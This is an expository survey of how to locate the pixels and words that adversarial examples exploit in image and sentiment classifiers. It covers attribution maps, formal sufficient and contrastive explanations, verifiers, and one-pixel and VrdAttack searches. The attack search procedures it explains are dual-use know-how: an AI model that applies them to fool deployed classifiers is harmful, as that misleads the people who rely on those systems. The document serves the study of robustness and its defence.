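# Locating the parts of an input that adversarial examples exploit, in images and in sentiment analysis

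## Adversarial examples and three meanings of "where"

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has altered, within set limits, so that the model gives a wrong answer although the right answer has not changed. The models discussed here are classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to assign each input one of a fixed number of labels. An image classifier takes the brightness values of the pixels and returns a label such as "flower" or "car". A sentiment classifier takes a text, often a film or product review, and labels it positive or negative, sometimes with a neutral class or a scale in between. Both turn the input into a long list of numbers (the features) and compute a score for each label. They output the label with the highest score, so an attacker needs to alter the input only enough for a wrong label to score highest.

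Adversarial examples are older than modern neural networks. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces early instances to 1988 and to spam filters in 2004. The most familiar example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values in a picture of a panda by roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The image classifier GoogLeNet then changed its label from panda to gibbon, with high confidence.

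### What the attacker may change

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition as two conditions: the altered input x′ lies within a distance ε of the original x (d(x′, x) < ε), and the predicted label differs (ŷ(x′) ≠ ŷ(x)). Neither condition involves the correct label, so if the classifier was already wrong about x, a change of label may correct the error. The distance limit therefore stands in for a human judgement that the picture still shows the same thing, or that the review still expresses the same opinion. The term "allowed changes" covers every alteration that such a limit permits.

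Attacks on images commonly use one of three bounds on the difference r = x′ − x. A bound on the number of changed pixels (the ℓ0 norm of r) lets the attacker change a few pixels to any colour; one attack in the review by Wiyatno and colleagues needs only one pixel. A bound on total change (the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes) allows a few large changes or many small ones. A bound on the largest single change (the ℓ∞ norm) lets the attacker alter every pixel, as long as none changes by more than ε.

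The choice of bound determines whether "where" has a useful answer. Goodfellow and colleagues show this with a linear score w·x, in which each feature has a fixed weight. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If no feature may change by more than ε, the most damaging η moves every feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With n features and weights of average magnitude m, the score shifts by εmn. For an image of 30,000 values, an ε of 0.007 and an average weight magnitude of 0.01, the shift is 2.1, although each value contributes only 0.00007 on average. On a linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s, the same method with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. One can still rank the pixels by their share of the damage, but the attack isn't confined to any one part of the image. Sparse attacks are more informative about location because they change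 only a few pixels or words, and the changed positions can be identified directly.

A word cannot be changed by 0.007, as a pixel value can. NIST names two difficulties that set language apart: the domain is discrete, and an adversarial text has to respect the meaning of the original. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021), a survey, describes three operations available to attackers, who can insert, remove or modify words. For sentiment classifiers, a common way to limit these changes is to give each word a list of acceptable substitutes and cap the number of edits. A review of 20 words with five substitutes each and a cap of two edits has 4,850 allowed variants, few enough to try them all. Without the cap, there are about 3.7 quadrillion. The substitutes have to be chosen carefully, because one that shifts the opinion of the review also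 shifts the correct label, and the altered text is then no longer adversarial.

### Influence, vulnerability and tampering

When a classifier labels a photograph "flower", asking where to look in the photograph can mean three things. The first is influence, or how much each part contributed to the prediction. The petals might score high and a strip of lawn close to zero. The second is vulnerability, or how easily allowed changes to a part would overturn the prediction. The lawn could be the weak spot if a faint pattern there would change the label to "butterfly" while the same amount of change to the petals would not. The third is tampering, an alteration already present in the picture. *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks* (2019) aims to locate tampering with explanation methods. In one of its examples, a flower photograph, the attack is confined to a single blossom.

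The same split appears in an invented film review: "A superb film with a slow start." The word "superb" contributes most to the positive label, "slow" counts against it, and "film" has almost no influence. If the classifier's training data contained "flick" mainly in scathing reviews, replacing "film" with "flick" could turn the label negative, though no reader would think the reviewer's opinion had changed. The vulnerability is therefore at "film". If a moderator receives the altered review, the tampering is at "flick", but a sincere reviewer might have written the same sentence. Whether an input was tampered with depends on its history, which may not be evident from the input. Citing research on detection, NIST warns that recognising adversarial examples appears to be as difficult as building a classifier that resists them.

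The answers can coincide. After a successful attack, restoring the altered positions restores the old label, so those positions form one vulnerable region of the altered input, provided that the limits also allow the reverse change. But the altered input may have other vulnerable regions, and a search for such regions does not favor the one that the attacker used.

Researchers sometimes conflate these meanings. In *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), an expert who had tried the paper's software wanted to retrain an image classifier with the wheels of cars masked, so that it would learn other features of cars. The paper calls the wheel regions "the vulnerable pixels". Masking them would reduce the wheels' influence on the classifier. One would have to measure separately whether small changes to the wheels overturn the label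 more easily than small changes elsewhere.

### Computing an attribution map

An attribution map, the usual tool for showing people where to look, gives each pixel or word a score for its contribution to a prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the main families of methods. We write f(x) for the model's score for the label in question.

The plain gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, measures how fast the score changes with a tiny change in feature i. It needs only one backward pass. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it debatable whether attribution should rest on changes this small, and finds the resulting maps too noisy to show more than a coarse region of interest. Gradient-times-input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, so a feature with value zero always gets an attribution of zero.

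Occlusion replaces part of the input with a neutral reference value, such as a grey patch, and takes the difference f(x) − f(x with the part replaced). Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. The procedure starts from a reference input, restores the true features one at a time in some order, notes how much the score changes when feature i arrives, and averages over all possible orders. With d features, and with v(S) as the score when only the features in the set S are present, this gives

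φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i. Exact computation takes 2^d evaluations and is generally out of reach above about 20 features, so in practice people rely on sampling.

Text requires an extra step because each word enters a neural classifier as an embedding, a vector of numbers, and so has a vector of gradients that must be reduced to one score. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, describe two ways to do this. The gradient vector's length measures how sensitive the classifier is at that position, and its dot product with the embedding gives gradient-times-input. Word occlusion instead sets the embedding to zero or removes the word, and takes n + 1 runs for a text of n words. Bastings and Filippova also point to a known weakness of occlusion, which is that the classifier's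 score may fall because the altered text looks unlike anything in the training data, regardless of how important the missing word is.

When a method compares the input with a reference, its result depends on the reference chosen. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the score f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). Each feature receives half of the credit when the reference is (0, 0), but feature 2 receives all of it when the reference is (1, 0). Both results are correct for their respective references. The survey also cites a study of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

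### A score with three features

A linear classifier can show the difference between influence and vulnerability. Its score is w·x, with weights w = (1, −0.4, 3), and it labels an input positive when the score is above zero. The input x = (0.55, 0.5, 0) scores 0.55 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.35, so its label is positive. An attacker may change each feature by at most 0.3 in either direction.

| Feature | Weight | Value | Gradient-times-input | Largest fall in score | Score after that change alone |
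|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.55 |

Feature 1 explains the positive label and feature 3 contributes nothing to it, but feature 3 is the only feature that can flip the label when changed alone. Occlusion and Shapley values, measured against a reference of zero, give the same attributions here as gradient-times-input, because each feature's effect on a linear score is independent of the others. Someone who used any of these three methods to look for the weak spot would therefore miss feature 3.

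The plain gradient does better. As *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) notes, the gradient of a linear model is w, whatthe input, so ranking features by the size of their gradient puts feature 3 first. This works because the model is linear and the limits are equal, which makes the largest fall for each feature exactly 0.3 times the size of its gradient. If the limits were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.05, the largest falls would be 0.4, 0.12 and 0.15. Only feature 1 could then flip the label alone, but ranking by gradient would still put feature 3 first. In a nonlinear network, a feature that matters a great deal to the prediction can have a gradient near zero because the score is flat around x, even though a change of 0.3 may reach well beyond the flat stretch.

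If the features are pixel values with a minimum of zero, feature 3 cannot decrease, and no single feature can flip the label. Features 1 and 2 together still can, because they can lower the score of 0.35 by 0.42. Vulnerability can therefore belong to a combination, which is why formal work on the subject uses minimal sets of features.

The two columns of the table differ in what they compare x with. Gradient-times-input compares x with zero. The vulnerability figures, 0.3, 0.12 and 0.9, come from comparing x with the most damaging allowed input, (0.25, 0.8, −0.3), and multiplying each difference by its weight. That input is easy to find in a linear model, but finding it in a deep network requires solving the attack first.

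Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, make the same distinction with an investment example. A model predicts future capital as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another, with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. The first investment accounts for $105,000 of the predicted $115,000, but an extra dollar adds $10 to the prediction if it goes into the second and only $1.05 if it goes into the first. Ancona and colleagues call attribution "global" when it measures contributions and "local" when it measures the effect of small changes, and they name adversarial perturbations as an application of local attribution. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) makes a related distinction for language models, in which an adversarial example explains by comparing the original input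 with a second one, whereas scores for input features concern only the original.

Papers define "saliency" and "sensitivity" differently, so the terms are easy to confuse. Bastings and Filippova reserve "saliency" for a word's contribution and use "sensitivity" for what the gradient measures. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses "saliency" for the gradient itself, as does much work on images. *Saliency Cards* (2022), a framework for documenting saliency methods, includes an attribute called input sensitivity. If a transformation such as an adversarial attack affects the output, the method should give importance to the transformed features, which gradient-times-input does not do for feature 3.

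### One method for images and sentiment?

It is not yet known whether a single localisation method, meaning any procedure that outputs positions in the input, can be used to answer the vulnerability question for both images and sentiment. There is some reason for optimism, because gradients and occlusion can be applied to both kinds of classifier, and Ancona and colleagues ran the same attribution methods on image sets and on IMDB film reviews. On a very shallow sentiment network, the methods they compared gave equivalent results. They interpret this as a sign that the network was behaving almost linearly, with each word contributing independently of its context. Such agreement is weak evidence about vulnerability, though, since the attributions in the three-feature example also agree perfectly.

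The harder obstacle is that the allowed changes vary from word to word. An image attacker usually faces the same numerical limit at every pixel, and the gradient worked in the table because the limits were equal. In a review, one word may have a dozen substitutes and its neighbour none, and the substitutes lie at different distances in the embedding space. The gradient at a word may be large but point in a direction where no acceptable substitute exists. A method that ranks positions by gradient alone can therefore rank the wrong word first, as it can whenever limits are unequal.

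## Formal results linking explanations and adversarial examples

Formal explainability uses logic and automated solvers to prove statements about classifiers. It works with sets of features rather than a ranking of single positions. Its definitions depend on what an attacker could achieve by changing the features in a set, so the explanations are directly relevant to a classifier's vulnerability.

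### Two kinds of minimal set

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, define two kinds of set for an input x and a distance bound ε. A set S of features is sufficient if every input within ε of x that agrees with x on S gets the same label as x. A set C is a vulnerable region if some input within ε of x agrees with x everywhere outside C and still gets a different label. With κ for the classifier's label, the conditions are:

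- S is sufficient: κ(x′) = κ(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S.
- C is a vulnerable region: κ(x′) ≠ κ(x) for some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i outside C.

A sufficient explanation is a minimal sufficient set, meaning that removing any feature makes it insufficient. A contrastive explanation is a vulnerable region that is minimal in the same sense.

In the linear example with three features, the score was 0.35, and an attacker could lower it by at most 0.3, 0.12 and 0.9 by changing features 1, 2 and 3 respectively. A set of features is a vulnerable region if its falls add up to at least 0.35. Feature 3 reaches this total alone, and features 1 and 2 reach it together with 0.42, so the contrastive explanations are {3} and {1, 2}. The sufficient explanations are {1, 3} and {2, 3}, because fixing the features in the first set leaves a possible fall of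 0.12, and fixing those in the second leaves 0.3.

Within a distance bound, a sufficient explanation lists features that someone would have to protect to keep the label from changing. Feature 3 belongs to both sufficient explanations even though its gradient-times-input is zero, so this list differs from a ranking of features by influence, although the literature presents a sufficient explanation as the answer to "why this prediction?", which sounds like a question about influence.

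The sets depend heavily on the bound ε. Huang and Marques-Silva give a classifier that outputs 1 when 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and apply it to the input (1, 1, 1). Without a bound, changing any one feature far enough changes the label, so the only sufficient explanation is the whole input. If the absolute changes can total at most 1, only feature 1 can change the label, so {1} is the only contrastive explanation and the only sufficient one. Raising ε never removes a vulnerable region, but a minimal region may stop being minimal, because changing only part of it may now be enough to change the label.

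The positions that a successful attack changes form a vulnerable region. If the attack shifts every pixel slightly, that region is the entire image. The link between explanations and adversarial examples is tighter when the bound is on the number of changed features. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) explains that, under this bound, a contrastive explanation with k features corresponds to an adversarial example that changes k features, which is the kind a sparse attack looks for.

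### Why each kind determines the other

A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them. The sufficient explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

1. Freeing more features only adds to the inputs that an attacker can reach. Any set that contains a vulnerable region is therefore a vulnerable region too.
2. A set S is sufficient exactly when the features outside S do not form a vulnerable region. Both statements mean that no allowed change outside S alters the label.
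3. Suppose S is sufficient but misses some contrastive explanation C. Then C lies entirely outside S, and by step 1 the features outside S form a vulnerable region. That contradicts step 2, so S hits every contrastive explanation.
4. Suppose S hits every contrastive explanation but is not sufficient. Then the features outside S form a vulnerable region, and dropping features from it until it is minimal gives a contrastive explanation that S misses. That is again a contradiction, so S is sufficient.

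The sufficient sets are therefore the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, so the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets. Exchanging the two kinds of explanation proves the other half of the result. In the example, the minimal sets that hit both {3} and {1, 2} are {1, 3} and {2, 3}, and the minimal sets that hit both {1, 3} and {2, 3} are {3} and {1, 2}.

It follows that a feature belongs to some sufficient explanation if and only if it belongs to some contrastive one. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states this result for explanations without a distance bound. If the three features are pixels that cannot fall below zero, feature 3 is harmless and appears in neither kind of explanation. The only contrastive explanation is then {1, 2}, and the sufficient ones are {1} and {2}.

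The proof needs only a finite number of features and a set of allowed inputs that includes x. It does not use distance, so it holds equally for pixels with different limits and for words with lists of substitutes. Suppose that in "A superb film with a slow start", the only allowed edit that turns the label negative is replacing "film" with "flick". Then {film} is the only explanation of either kind, so the explanations omit "superb", even though it is the most influential word.

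This result builds on a hitting-set duality that Reiter proved in 1987 for the diagnosis of faulty systems. In 2019 Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva related explanations to counterexamples, but their explanations hold across the whole input space. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that this version does not readily apply to explanations of a single input. Ignatiev and colleagues proved a duality for single inputs in 2020 without a bound, which Huang and Marques-Silva added. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) describes another way to reach the duality for single inputs, using a known result in logic that links minimal groups of constraints that contradict one another with minimal groups whose removal restores consistency.

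### Computing the sets

The computation relies on an oracle, a program that decides whether an adversarial example exists when certain features are held fixed. Neural network verifiers such as Marabou can serve as the oracle, since they either prove that no input in a region changes the label or return an input that does.

To find a sufficient explanation, the deletion algorithm starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time. If the oracle then finds an adversarial example, the algorithm fixes the feature again. In the three-feature example, freeing feature 1 produces no adversarial example, but freeing feature 2 as well allows a fall of 0.42, so the algorithm fixes feature 2 again. Freeing feature 3 also allows an adversarial example, so the result is {2, 3}. If the algorithm had started with feature 2, it would have returned {1, 3}. To find a contrastive explanation, the reverse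 procedure starts with every feature free, fixes them one at a time, and frees a feature again whenever fixing it removes the last adversarial example.

Either procedure needs one oracle call per feature. If a call times out during the search for a sufficient explanation, Huang and Marques-Silva keep the feature fixed. The resulting explanation is still sufficient but may include unnecessary features. They tested the deletion algorithm on 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a verifier may have to consider two cases for each unit. Earlier formal methods had handled a few tens of such units. These networks have only five inputs, so the experiment tested the algorithm on large networks but not on large inputs.

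Deletion finds a minimal set but not necessarily the smallest one. A search based on hitting sets can find the smallest. It keeps a list of the vulnerable regions found so far and computes a smallest set of features that contains at least one from each region. It then fixes those features and calls the oracle. If the oracle finds an adversarial example, the search adds the changed positions to the list and repeats. Otherwise the current set is a smallest sufficient explanation, because any sufficient set must contain a feature from every region on the list. In the example, the list might grow from nothing to {3} and then to {3} and {1, 2}, at which point {1, 3} passes the check. Computing a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, although *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* notes that modern solvers can do it in practice.

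Izza and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, also list many explanations of one image and score each pixel by the share of contrastive explanations that contain it. These scores form a heat map but lose information. In the three-feature example, every feature appears in one of the two contrastive explanations and scores one half, although only feature 3 can change the label on its own.

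### Robust explanations for sentiment classifiers

Formal explanations considered bounded changes to text before they did so for images. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, treat each word as one feature and allow its embedding to move within a region. This region is either a ball of radius ε around the embedding or the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the k closest words. All words outside the explanation may change at once, so the guarantee covers every combination of substitutes for any number of these words.

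With the ball, the smallest sufficient explanation for the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" was already the entire review at ε = 0.1. La Malfa and colleagues used boxes for most of their experiments because k was easier to interpret and verification was faster.

Their method also takes a cost function, which assigns each word a positive cost, and looks for the sufficient set with the lowest total cost. Equal costs give the explanation with the fewest words. A user can also require or exclude certain words. If no sufficient explanation exists without a film director's name, La Malfa and colleagues call the decision biased with respect to that name. By step 2 of the proof, the name alone is then a vulnerable region. In one SST example, the proper names in a sentence about an Austin Powers film formed such a region for a network that read 10 words, with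 k = 27.

Hitting-set search often stalled on these classifiers. An adversarial example from the verifier may change many words, and it then rules out few candidates because most already contain one of those words. La Malfa and colleagues therefore added batches of sparse attacks, which perturb a few features along the sign of the gradient, and kept those that succeeded with few changes. They also tried a branch-and-bound search for the largest set of words that can safely vary. The times below are in seconds, for balls with ε = 0.05 and a time limit of two hours.

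| Text | Hitting sets | Hitting sets with sparse attacks | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| "insanely hilarious!" | 88 | 9 | 48 |
| "this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" | 115 | 10 | 0.4 |
| A tweet that begins "I just seen ur tweetz" | over the limit | 159 | 931 |

The attacks saved a great deal of time on all three texts, but neither of the two faster searches was always better. The attacks do not weaken the guarantee, because the final set must still pass verification.

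The experiments used 40 texts of 10 to 100 words from each of three collections: sentences from film reviews (SST), tweets, and IMDB reviews. The classifiers were fully connected and convolutional networks with at most about 20,000 parameters, and each word's embedding had only five numbers. Their accuracy ranged from 69% to 89%. Many explanations consisted of words that a reader would also pick out, but the weaker classifiers produced some with seemingly irrelevant words such as "film" and "and". Such words are useful for studying vulnerability, since each belongs to some minimal vulnerable region.

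La Malfa and colleagues also tested Anchors, a method that looks for words which, if kept, preserve the prediction under nearly all random rewrites of the rest. On the fully connected networks, the anchors preserved the prediction in 99.6% of rewrites for SST and 97.5% for tweets, but only 12.5% and 7.5% of the anchors were sufficient within the boxes. On the convolutional networks, 0% and 5.4% were sufficient. Random rewrites can evidently miss the rare changes that an attacker would look for. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anchors, because a box also contains points that are not the embedding of any word, so some of the failures may involve inputs that nobody could write.

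### VeriX and contrastive regions in images

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applied bounded explanations to images, using the deletion algorithm with Marabou as the oracle. The result depends on the order in which the algorithm frees the pixels, so *VeriX* freed the least sensitive ones first. It measured sensitivity by a form of occlusion, replacing each pixel with zero or its inverted value and recording the change in the score. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, this reduced the average explanation from 294 pixels in random order to 181. On GTSRB, a set of traffic signs, the reduction was smaller, from 384 pixels to 357.

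An attribution score can therefore help order the search for an explanation, even if the score is not a reliable explanation itself. But the choice of score matters. Izza and Marques-Silva tried an ordering based on LIME, which fits a simple model to randomly perturbed copies of the input, and it performed poorly. Many pixels that LIME ranked highly were not in the explanation, and some with low scores were relevant.

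The VeriX explanations of digits include many black background pixels. In a "2", certain pixels must stay black because making them white could turn the digit into a "0" or a "3". If black is stored as zero, gradient-times-input gives these pixels a score of zero, as it did with feature 3. On the traffic signs, the explanations were mostly within the sign.

Changing a highlighted pixel alone may not change the label. VeriX supplies an altered image for each pixel in the explanation, but that image may also change any pixel that the algorithm has already allowed to vary. The image shows that changing the highlighted pixel can complete an attack, which may involve hundreds of other pixels. Finding a small group of pixels that can change the label requires contrastive explanations.

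Izza and Marques-Silva compute these with a parallel search that tests blocks of pixels at once. They compared it with a binary search on five networks. On the three largest, the binary search never finished within four hours, while the parallel search, running 30 processes, always did. On the two smaller MNIST networks, the binary search failed on 20% and 35% of the images, but its average times on the rest were close to those of the parallel search.

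| Work | Classifier | Set found | Average size | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | MNIST, fully connected, 20 ReLU units | Sufficient | 181 of 784 pixels | 175 s |
| Wu and colleagues | GTSRB, convolutional, 20 ReLU units | Sufficient | 357 of 1,024 pixels | 854 s |
| Izza and Marques-Silva | MNIST, fully connected | Contrastive | 186 of 784 pixels | 588 s |
| Izza and Marques-Silva | MNIST, convolutional | Contrastive | 572 of 784 pixels | 933 s |

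The minimal vulnerable regions in the last row cover 73% of the image on average, so they do little to locate a specific weak spot. Keeping any one of a region's pixels unchanged would defeat the attack, but smaller regions may exist in the same images, because a minimal region is not necessarily the smallest one. However, when every pixel can change by only a limited amount, an attack may have to change many pixels together to change the label, and an exact method will then correctly return most of the image.

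Wu and colleagues reached larger networks by using a verifier that sometimes returns "unknown". One explanation took about half an hour on a network with 50,960 ReLU units and nearly two and a half hours on one with 106,416. The algorithm keeps a pixel fixed when the verifier returns "unknown", so an explanation may include pixels that are harmless to change. It is therefore no longer guaranteed to be minimal, and its pixels are no longer proven parts of an attack. It is still sufficient, meaning that changes to the remaining pixels provably cannot alter the label.

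### Verified perturbation analysis

Proving statements about a whole range of inputs can also yield an ordinary heat map. Verified perturbation analysis passes all allowed inputs through the network together, as ranges of values, and obtains a lower and an upper bound on each class score. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, build a method called EVA on these bounds. They start from the adversarial overlap,

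AO = max [f_c′(x + δ) − f_c(x + δ)],

where c is the predicted class, c′ any other class and δ any allowed change. A positive overlap means that some allowed change overturns the label. The exact value is too hard to compute, so EVA uses an upper bound, which is the highest upper bound among the other classes minus the lower bound for class c. The score of a group of pixels is the drop in this quantity when the group has to keep its values.

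In the three-feature example, with the score of the negative class set to zero, the overlap is 0.97. Fixing features 1, 2 and 3 in turn lowers it by 0.3, 0.12 and 0.9, which exactly match the largest falls. With the unequal limits of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.05, for which the gradient was misleading, EVA's scores are 0.4, 0.12 and 0.15, so it also correctly ranks feature 1 first.

The bounds are loose in a deep network, which limits what the scores can prove. An upper bound of zero or less on the overlap proves that no adversarial example exists, but a positive bound does not prove that one exists. Each score is the difference between two upper bounds, so it may be larger or smaller than the true drop. Fel and colleagues emphasise that EVA covers every allowed input, but this does not guarantee that it ranks the regions correctly.

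Their experiments suggest that the looseness of the bounds affects the ranking. On MNIST, replacing the loosest bounding method with the tightest combination lowered the average bound on the overlap from 4.58 to 1.55. The score on the deletion test, which replaces the top-ranked pixels and tracks how quickly the prediction weakens, improved from 0.148 to 0.089 (lower is better). The best of the eight other methods they ran on MNIST scored 0.185. On Robustness-S, a measure based on attacks, EVA came second to Greedy-AS, which builds its maps from repeated attacks. EVA took 1.3 seconds to generate 500 MNIST explanations, compared with 335 seconds for Greedy-AS.

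Bounding the whole network required too much computation for ImageNet photographs. Fel and colleagues instead sampled perturbed images, recorded the range of activations in the second-to-last layer, and computed verified bounds only from that layer to the output. Sampling can miss extreme values, so the result is no longer guaranteed, and 100 explanations still took 6,454 seconds.

### Pixels, words and the choice of allowed changes

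The duality holds for both images and text, but what we can conclude from a computed set depends on how well the allowed changes match the ones people care about. For images, the main difficulty is choosing ε. Wu and colleagues show two correct explanations for the same handwritten "0". At ε = 1%, every pixel is irrelevant, so the explanation is empty, while at 5% it begins to include the outline of the digit.

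For text, the box around a word's neighbours contains points that correspond to no word, so a verifier may report a vulnerable region that no rewriting of the review could exploit. A proof that the label is safe is more reliable, since it covers all k neighbours as well as the space between them. But the neighbours may not be acceptable substitutes. La Malfa and colleagues trained the embeddings on the sentiment task, which brings together words that indicate the same label, whether or not they mean the same thing. The box may also leave out an acceptable synonym, which the proof then does not cover.

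A review has far fewer features than an image, but this only partly helps the verifier, because each word enters the network as several numbers. A text of 100 words with five numbers per word gives the network 500 inputs, compared with 784 for an MNIST digit. Embeddings with hundreds of numbers per word would give it tens of thousands. La Malfa and colleagues chose five as a compromise between accuracy and the ability to prove anything.

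Word substitutions can be checked without a verifier if the lists of substitutes are short and the number of edits is capped. The review of 20 words, with five substitutes each and at most two edits, has 4,850 variants. Running the classifier on all of them shows which words and pairs of words are vulnerable regions, and the minimal hitting sets of those regions are the sufficient explanations. This works for a classifier of any size because it needs only the predicted labels. The same approach is feasible for an MNIST digit when only one pixel is changed at a time. Each pixel can take 255 other values, which gives about 200,000 variants of the image. Allowing two changed pixels adds about 20 billion more.

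## Experiments that search for vulnerable pixels and patches in images

Every successful attack exposes a vulnerable region, so researchers can look for weak spots by running attacks and recording which pixels change. They can do this even for networks far too large for a verifier. Attacks differ in how much they reveal about location. If an attack changes every pixel, the region it exposes is the whole image. The sizes of the changes add little, because changes made under an ℓ∞ bound tend to look like noise spread evenly over the image.

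Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing vulnerable regions through diverse adversarial examples*, illustrate the problem with maps of three standard attacks. They divide the network's loss of confidence equally among the changed pixels, ignoring any differences between them, which is partly why an attack on every pixel produces a flat map. Their own method avoids this by changing only one pixel per attack, so that pixel accounts for the whole effect.

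### The one-pixel attack

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, let the attacker change one pixel to any colour. Their attack needs only the network's output probabilities. It searches with differential evolution, a method that improves a population of candidate solutions by combining them. Each candidate specifies a pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The search starts with 400 random candidates. In each round, it creates a new candidate for each existing one by adding half the difference between two random candidates to a third. The new candidate replaces the existing one if it is more effective, and the search ends after at most 100 rounds.

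The main tests used CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. Among images that the networks classified correctly, altering one pixel changed the predicted label of 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% on three convolutional networks. The better-known figures of 64% to 73% come from a noisier version of the data and include images that the networks had already misclassified. Slightly changing all 1,024 pixels succeeded on more than 90% of images for two of the networks. Altering one pixel also changed the label of 16% of 150 larger photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Although the attack altered only one pixel, the colour change was large, typically 123 to 158 of 255 levels in each channel.

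*Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) cautions that a network vulnerable to the usual attacks may resist one-pixel attacks, and vice versa. A part of an image that is vulnerable under one set of allowed changes may therefore not be vulnerable under another.

The attack shows that an image has a vulnerable pixel, but not how many. On the noisier data, Su and colleagues also tried changing random pixels to random colours, and these changes succeeded on 50%, 42% and 16% of images for the three networks. Many images must therefore contain several vulnerable pixels. Differential evolution tends to miss most of them because its candidates converge on the strongest one. When Zhao and colleagues ran the attack ten times on each image and pooled the results, they found only 1.3 to 2.7 pixels per vulnerable image.

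### How VrdAttack spreads the search

Zhao and colleagues call their method the Vulnerable Region Discovery Attack, or VrdAttack. It uses the same five-number candidates but ranks them differently. The raw fitness Fᵢ of a candidate is one minus the probability that the network still gives the correct label. VrdAttack divides this by a measure of crowding:

F′ᵢ = Fᵢ / Σⱼ sh(dᵢⱼ), where sh(d) = 1 − (d/σ)^α if d < σ, and sh(d) = 0 otherwise.

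Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the pixels that candidates i and j change, σ is the sharing radius, and α controls how fast the penalty fades with distance. The sum includes the candidate itself, which contributes 1.

For CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues set α to 1 and σ to four pixels. Suppose three candidates change the same pixel and each has a raw fitness of 0.9. If no other candidates are nearby, each one's fitness is divided by three, which gives 0.3. A candidate with a raw fitness of 0.5 and no neighbours within four pixels keeps that fitness, so it ranks above all three. If it had a neighbour one pixel away, its divisor would rise from 1 to 1.75 and its fitness would fall to 0.29.

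In each round, 200 candidates produce 200 new ones. VrdAttack ranks all 400 by F′ and drops the lower half, but always keeps the candidate with the highest raw fitness. After 100 rounds, it applies each remaining candidate to the original image separately and discards those that fail to change the label. The heatmap then shows, for each successful pixel, how far confidence in the correct label fell. A Gaussian filter smooths the published heatmaps, so the coloured areas extend somewhat beyond the pixels that the search confirmed.

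Zhao and colleagues use "vulnerable region" for the whole collection of these pixels. In the formal work, each of these pixels is its own vulnerable region, and it is also a contrastive explanation if the attacker may change only one pixel. A sufficient explanation must share a feature with every contrastive explanation, so under this limit there is only one sufficient explanation, and it contains all the vulnerable pixels. A complete heatmap would therefore show exactly which pixels need protection against one-pixel attacks.

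### How complete the map is

The table compares three searches on correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. Each cell gives the share of images with at least one vulnerable pixel, followed by the average number of vulnerable pixels found in those images. The enumeration visits every pixel in turn and tries to improve ten candidate colours over four rounds.

| Search | ResNet18 | Network in Network | VGG16 | Seconds per image |
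|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel attack, ten runs | 27.2%; 1.3 | 32.0%; 1.9 | 58.4%; 2.7 | 37–42 |
| Enumeration of pixels | 28.5%; 23.3 | 32.1%; 31.9 | 60.0%; 30.6 | 7.5–8.4 |
| VrdAttack | 28.4%; 37.3 | 32.6%; 40.8 | 60.2%; 41.7 | 4.0–4.6 |

The searches found nearly the same share of vulnerable images but different numbers of vulnerable pixels. Enumeration would find every vulnerable pixel if it tried enough colours at each one. It found fewer than VrdAttack because, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, the roughly 40 colours it tried per pixel often did not include one that works. Enumeration used 40,960 queries to the network per image, about twice as many as VrdAttack, but spread them evenly over all pixels.

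VrdAttack's counts are therefore lower bounds, and the true numbers are unknown. An exhaustive search, which tries every colour at every pixel, would take about 17 billion queries for one CIFAR-10 image. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) cites an adjustable version of exhaustive search called AESOP.

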